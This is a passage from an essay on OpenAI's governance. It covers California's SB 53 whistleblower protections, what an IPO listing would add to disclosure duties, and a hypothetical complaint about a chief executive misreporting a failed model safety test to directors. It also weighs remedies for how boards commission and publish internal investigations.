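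SB 53 would probably not have protected the three researchers for talking to METR or Greenblatt. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, explained in a post quoted by Nolan that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thought California probably shouldn't protect the second group. He withheld judgement on the dismissals until more was known about what the three had shared and with whom.

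### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reported that the company wanted to announce the filing before it leaked and had not decided on timing. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) described the filing as preliminary. As far as is known, OpenAI's shares were not yet trading in early December.

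The law against misleading investors already applies to OpenAI. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would also have duties concerning its board and regular disclosure. A listed company needs an audit committee of independent directors. The committee must have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. The chief executive must certify that he has told the committee and the auditors about any fraud involving management. If the outside auditors find evidence of a serious illegal act and the board does not deal with it, the matter can reach the SEC within days.

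None of this requires a company to announce that it is investigating its chief executive or to publish the result. A listed company that dismisses its chief executive must disclose the departure within four business days, but it need not give the reason. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence can make a company liable under the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something else the company has stated misleading. A listed OpenAI could still have faced liability for a summary as selective as the one from March 2024 if the omitted findings made the published ones misleading.

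If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. Had OpenAI been listed, Toner and McCauley could have used this rule to put their reasons on the public record in November 2023, though the company might have argued that the rule did not apply because they left under a negotiated deal.

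Shareholders' right to inspect a company's books would help them less than Farrow suggested. In 2025, Delaware limited that right mostly to formal records, such as minutes and papers that the board received, and an oral briefing produces few of these. The WilmerHale review also belonged to the nonprofit's board, while outside shareholders would own part of the company that the nonprofit controls. They would first have to persuade a judge that they could inspect the nonprofit's records.

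### A complaint in December 2026

Suppose that in December 2026, the head of an OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous abilities learns that the chief executive told the directors a new model had passed a test. She has the results, which show that the model failed, and she reports this through the internal channel.

SB 53 covers employees like her. If she reasonably believes the failed test points to a catastrophic risk, OpenAI must not punish her for reporting it and must send her monthly updates. The other directors must see her complaint within the quarter, but they might not see it until the end. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the attorney general, because a false statement to directors is not one of the safety incidents the law requires companies to report. She can tell the attorney general herself and keep her protection. If she sends the results to METR without permission, she is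 in much the same position as Korbak.

She would be safer making her report than Aschenbrenner was sending his memo to the directors, for which he says he received a warning. But if she had instead discovered that the chief executive hid a personal investment from the directors, SB 53 would not normally apply. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she reasonably believed he had broken a law or regulation, and hiding an investment from a board isn't always illegal.

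The board then decides what to do. Delaware law does not oblige it to hire an outside firm, but directors can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore a serious warning. They therefore have a strong reason to act, and most boards would set up a committee, as OpenAI did in 2023. A chief executive with a seat on the board should stay out of the decision. The committee picks the law firm and decides what to investigate and how to receive the findings. If the complaint concerns safety, Kolter's committee at the foundation could insist on being told, or on stopping the model's release, without deciding whether anyone lied.

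| Question | He misled directors about a safety test | He hid a personal investment | What a listing would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the complaint? | Directors and officers, with no duty to tell him, within a quarter if SB 53 applies | Nobody under SB 53; company policy decides | The audit committee, if the complaint concerns accounting or fraud |
| Who chooses the investigator? | The board or its committee | The board or its committee | The audit committee can hire its own lawyers |
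| Must anyone write a report? | No, but the employee gets monthly updates if SB 53 applies | No | No general duty |
| Must the company publish the result? | No | No | Only if silence would make another statement misleading |

If the committee concludes in March 2027 that the chief executive lied but decides to keep him, it can lawfully receive its lawyers' findings orally and publish nothing. The head of the testing team would learn what action the company had taken, but possibly not whether the lawyers had believed her.

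### What the remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is to give a written report to every director except those whose conduct is under investigation. The report would stay privileged, and directors who joined later could read it.

Lawyers are less candid in a written report. A lawyer who tells two directors privately that she did not believe a witness may write only that "recollections differed", because a judge might read it. The committee can instead hold a frank discussion with the lawyers first and then get a written report on what the evidence showed. It can also keep witnesses' names out of the main text and have the lawyers hold the list that identifies them.

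Publishing a redacted version is harder on witnesses because few people see a chief executive's conduct up close, so colleagues can often guess who described a particular meeting. The press had connected Murati and Sutskever with the complaints against Altman before the summary came out. Fear of exposure also changes what people are willing to put in writing. According to the report that Comer cited, some OpenAI employees avoided a Slack channel about the proposed Helion investment because they worried their comments might end up in court.

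Some of WilmerHale's witnesses were not reassured by secrecy, because they were discussing Altman and he was still their boss. Firm promises about who will see an interview, and real consequences for retaliation, would probably help witnesses more than not writing a report.

A committee could answer the main question without publishing even a redacted report, by listing the allegations in general terms and stating whether the evidence supported each one, contradicted it or was inconclusive. For Altman, one line might have dealt with the claim that he misquoted one director to another to get Toner off the board. That line would not have told the people involved anything new about who had given evidence. Opponents in court would argue that publishing the list waived OpenAI's privilege over the unpublished material. OpenAI accepted some of that risk in 2024, when it published WilmerHale's conclusions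 about the prior board's motives.

Having someone independent choose the investigator is the most attractive remedy but the hardest to arrange. The foundation's directors who do not sit on the company's board could do it, but there may be only two of them, and one of them, Kolter, attends the company's meetings. An attorney general could approve the firm, though an elected official may have political reasons to favour a harsh or lenient investigator. A board could also name a firm before anyone has been accused. The chief executive might influence that choice too, but he would not yet know what allegations the firm would investigate.

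The witnesses' main objection to the WilmerHale review was that the lawyers asked about the board's quarrel and showed less interest in Altman's honesty. Having someone else hire the firm would not have fixed that, so whoever picks the firm also has to set its questions. They should publish those questions at the start, along with a promise about what will be released at the end. Witnesses would then know the terms before they spoke, and the directors would make the promise before they knew whom the findings would embarrass.
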